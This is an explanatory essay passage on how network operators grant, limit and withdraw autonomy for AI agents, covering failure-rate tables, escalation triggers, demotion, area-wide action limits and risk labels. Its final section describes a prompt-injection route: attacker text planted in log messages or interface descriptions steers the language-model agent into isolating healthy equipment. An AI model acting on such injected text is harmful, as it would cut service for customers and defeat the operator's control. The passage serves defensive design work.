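| 10 million customers, ten hours to undo | 6 billion | 1 in 5 million | About 15 million |
| 10 million customers, undone after ten minutes | 100 million | About 1 in 83,000 | About 250,000 |
| 100,000 customers, undone after ten minutes | 1 million | About 1 in 830 | About 2,500 |

The first version needs 15 million trials. No operator will ever make that many core routing changes, so a track record can't justify letting an agent make this version alone. The smallest version needs 2,500 trials, which a large operator might collect over several years, or sooner if it makes many similar changes. Making the most dangerous actions smaller is therefore the only realistic way to let an agent take them alone.

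For the cell restart, requiring approval isn't worthwhile at any realistic failure rate. The agent still needs a track record, because the rule only compares acting alone with asking first, and doesn't cover whether the agent should restart cells at all. An agent that restarts healthy cells should lose permission to restart any, even if each restart does little harm.

A track record is useful only if the operator knows which agent it belongs to. In Fierce Network's *NGMN*, Johann Reindl and Guenter Klas, who led the Alliance's work on agents, say stable identities are essential once several agents work together in a live network, though a trial with one agent can do without them. An operator should also keep a separate record for each kind of action.

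### How an agent loses autonomy

The operator needs to decide in advance what will make an agent lose permission to act. Smith and Palin provide a useful starting list. The agent must pass the problem to a person if:

- the network gets worse after an action and the agent has to roll it back;
- it has tried to fix the same problem three times without success;
- it has reached its hourly limit, five actions by default, and problems remain;
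- two or more critical routing alarms appear in the same round of measurements.

The last trigger matters because routers may already be finding new paths around a failure, and further changes could make the network less stable. The agent must also stop acting if it can't reach its language model, notify people or write to its log. After it hands over a problem, it must not retry the same repair unless a person allows it or the problem clears and later returns.

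These triggers pause the agent, but the operator also has to decide when to move it back a stage. A single error is a poor reason to do so for small, frequent actions, because even a very reliable agent will make several mistakes a day at 240 actions an hour. The operator should move it back only when its failure rate rises clearly above the limit. For an action that can affect a whole region, one serious error is enough, because estimating the failure rate reliably would mean accepting several large outages.

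Demotion also creates work for reviewers, so the operator should demote the agent only for the kind of action that went wrong, with older rule-based software as a fallback. The NGMN Alliance suggests trust scores that gradually give less weight to old results, so an agent would need recent good results to keep its autonomy. Otherwise, a good record from last year might hide a decline since the last software update.

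### Uncertain probabilities and harms

The rule can guide many decisions without precise values of *p* and *H*, which operators rarely know. In the cell restart, acting alone would still be better if *p* and *H* were both five times higher. In the routing change, the harm that approval prevents is 50,000 times the cost of a review, so no plausible error in the estimates would make approval the worse choice.

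The objection is much stronger for the urgent repair. If the agent's failure rate is 1 per cent instead of 5, approval at a catch rate of 0.6 prevents 7.2 million customer-minutes of harm, which no longer outweighs the harm caused by waiting. At a failure rate of 10 per cent, it prevents 72 million, which easily outweighs it. An operator that can't tell which rate is right should avoid having to decide during an outage whether to wait for approval. It can agree a few core repairs with engineers beforehand and test them in a simulator, so the agent can use them immediately under specified conditions.

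Average harm is also the wrong measure when a rare outcome is intolerable. Counting customer-minutes treats five minutes of being unable to call an ambulance the same as five minutes of being unable to watch a video. Emergency calls need a separate limit, such as a ban on unapproved actions that could interrupt them where they still work. This ban wouldn't apply to a cell that has already failed, because waiting for approval there also leaves people unable to call.

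*When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when people should check an agent's steps, suggests exploring mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. 1Finity's *From automation to autonomy* (2026), a vendor's guide for network operators, recommends asking what harm an agent could do, at worst, before a person intervenes, and how to undo it. Operators can answer these questions without knowing how accurate the agent is, so they are a better starting point for a new agent.

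### Small actions that add up

The rule applies to one action at a time, but actions that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. Putting one cell to sleep at night is safe if its neighbours cover the same streets. If an agent then puts each neighbour to sleep for the same reason, the whole area can lose service.

Errors can also build on each other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models this with a formula in which the harm from each unreviewed action rises with the share of actions that nobody reviews. In its example of a low-stakes agent, an unreviewed action does about a third as much harm as a review costs. Reviewing nothing would be best if errors stayed separate, but when they spread, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. When the harm is 80 per cent of the review cost, the best policy is to review 92 per cent of actions. The model is illustrative,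 but its results support reviewing a random sample of even low-risk actions.

The operator needs a limit for each area of the network as well as for each agent. Smith and Palin's default of five actions an hour applies to an agent that manages a single device, so a network with 1,000 such agents could make 5,000 changes an hour without any agent exceeding its limit. A limit for an area could cap the share of cells that may be asleep or under repair at the same time. When one piece of reasoning leads to 200 similar actions, the operator should treat them as a single action with the combined blast radius.

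### Wrong risk labels

If the level of oversight depends on an action's risk rating, a wrong rating leads to the wrong oversight. Rogers' risk algorithm rated the phase of its upgrade that caused a national outage as low risk, and Nokia rated the work behind Optus's failure as having no impact. A scheme based on these ratings would have relaxed its checks in both cases.

The agent that proposes an action shouldn't be the only one to rate its risk, because the misunderstanding that produced a wrong action can also make that action look safe. A separate program can count the customers and emergency services that depend on the equipment. If its data are missing or out of date, it should rate the risk as high. Smith and Palin apply the same principle by blocking the action when a safety check fails.

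Permissions that don't depend on risk labels provide a second defence. Smith and Palin forbid agents to change routing filters or delete sections of a configuration, even if the operator wants to allow it. This ban would have stopped an agent from deleting the filter at Rogers, whatever risk label the deletion had. But it would also stop the agent from putting the filter back, so people would have to make some urgent repairs themselves.

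They also limit each action to one target, such as a single interface, and forbid sequences in which later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, they forbid moving traffic away from an interface, changing the interface and moving the traffic back. The caution is understandable because such sequences can fail halfway. But Optus missed the first of these steps, moving the traffic away. A tested procedure that combines the steps and checks each one would often be safer than separate small actions.

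### Attackers who act faster than approvers

Security teams may object that an attacker can do serious damage while the agent waits for permission. This is a strong argument for autonomy in some cases, and the rule already accounts for the harm from delay. During an attack, the agent should usually take a defensive action without approval if the action is easy to reverse.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security system that may take only reversible actions on its own, such as isolating an email or ending a live session. It needs explicit human authorisation to wipe data or destroy a credential. The system must prepare a script to reverse each action it proposes, and it first tests the action on a digital twin to catch mistakes such as cutting off the only working domain-name server.

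Attackers can also exploit fast defences. Smith and Palin warn that an attacker who can insert text into a log message or an interface description may influence the language model that reads it. A false sign of an attack could then lead the agent to isolate healthy equipment. The agent's past failure rate is a poor guide to this risk, because the attacker chooses when and how to deceive the agent. The operator should therefore limit how much equipment the agent can isolate without a person's approval, and make sure that engineers can restore all the isolated equipment from outside the affected network.
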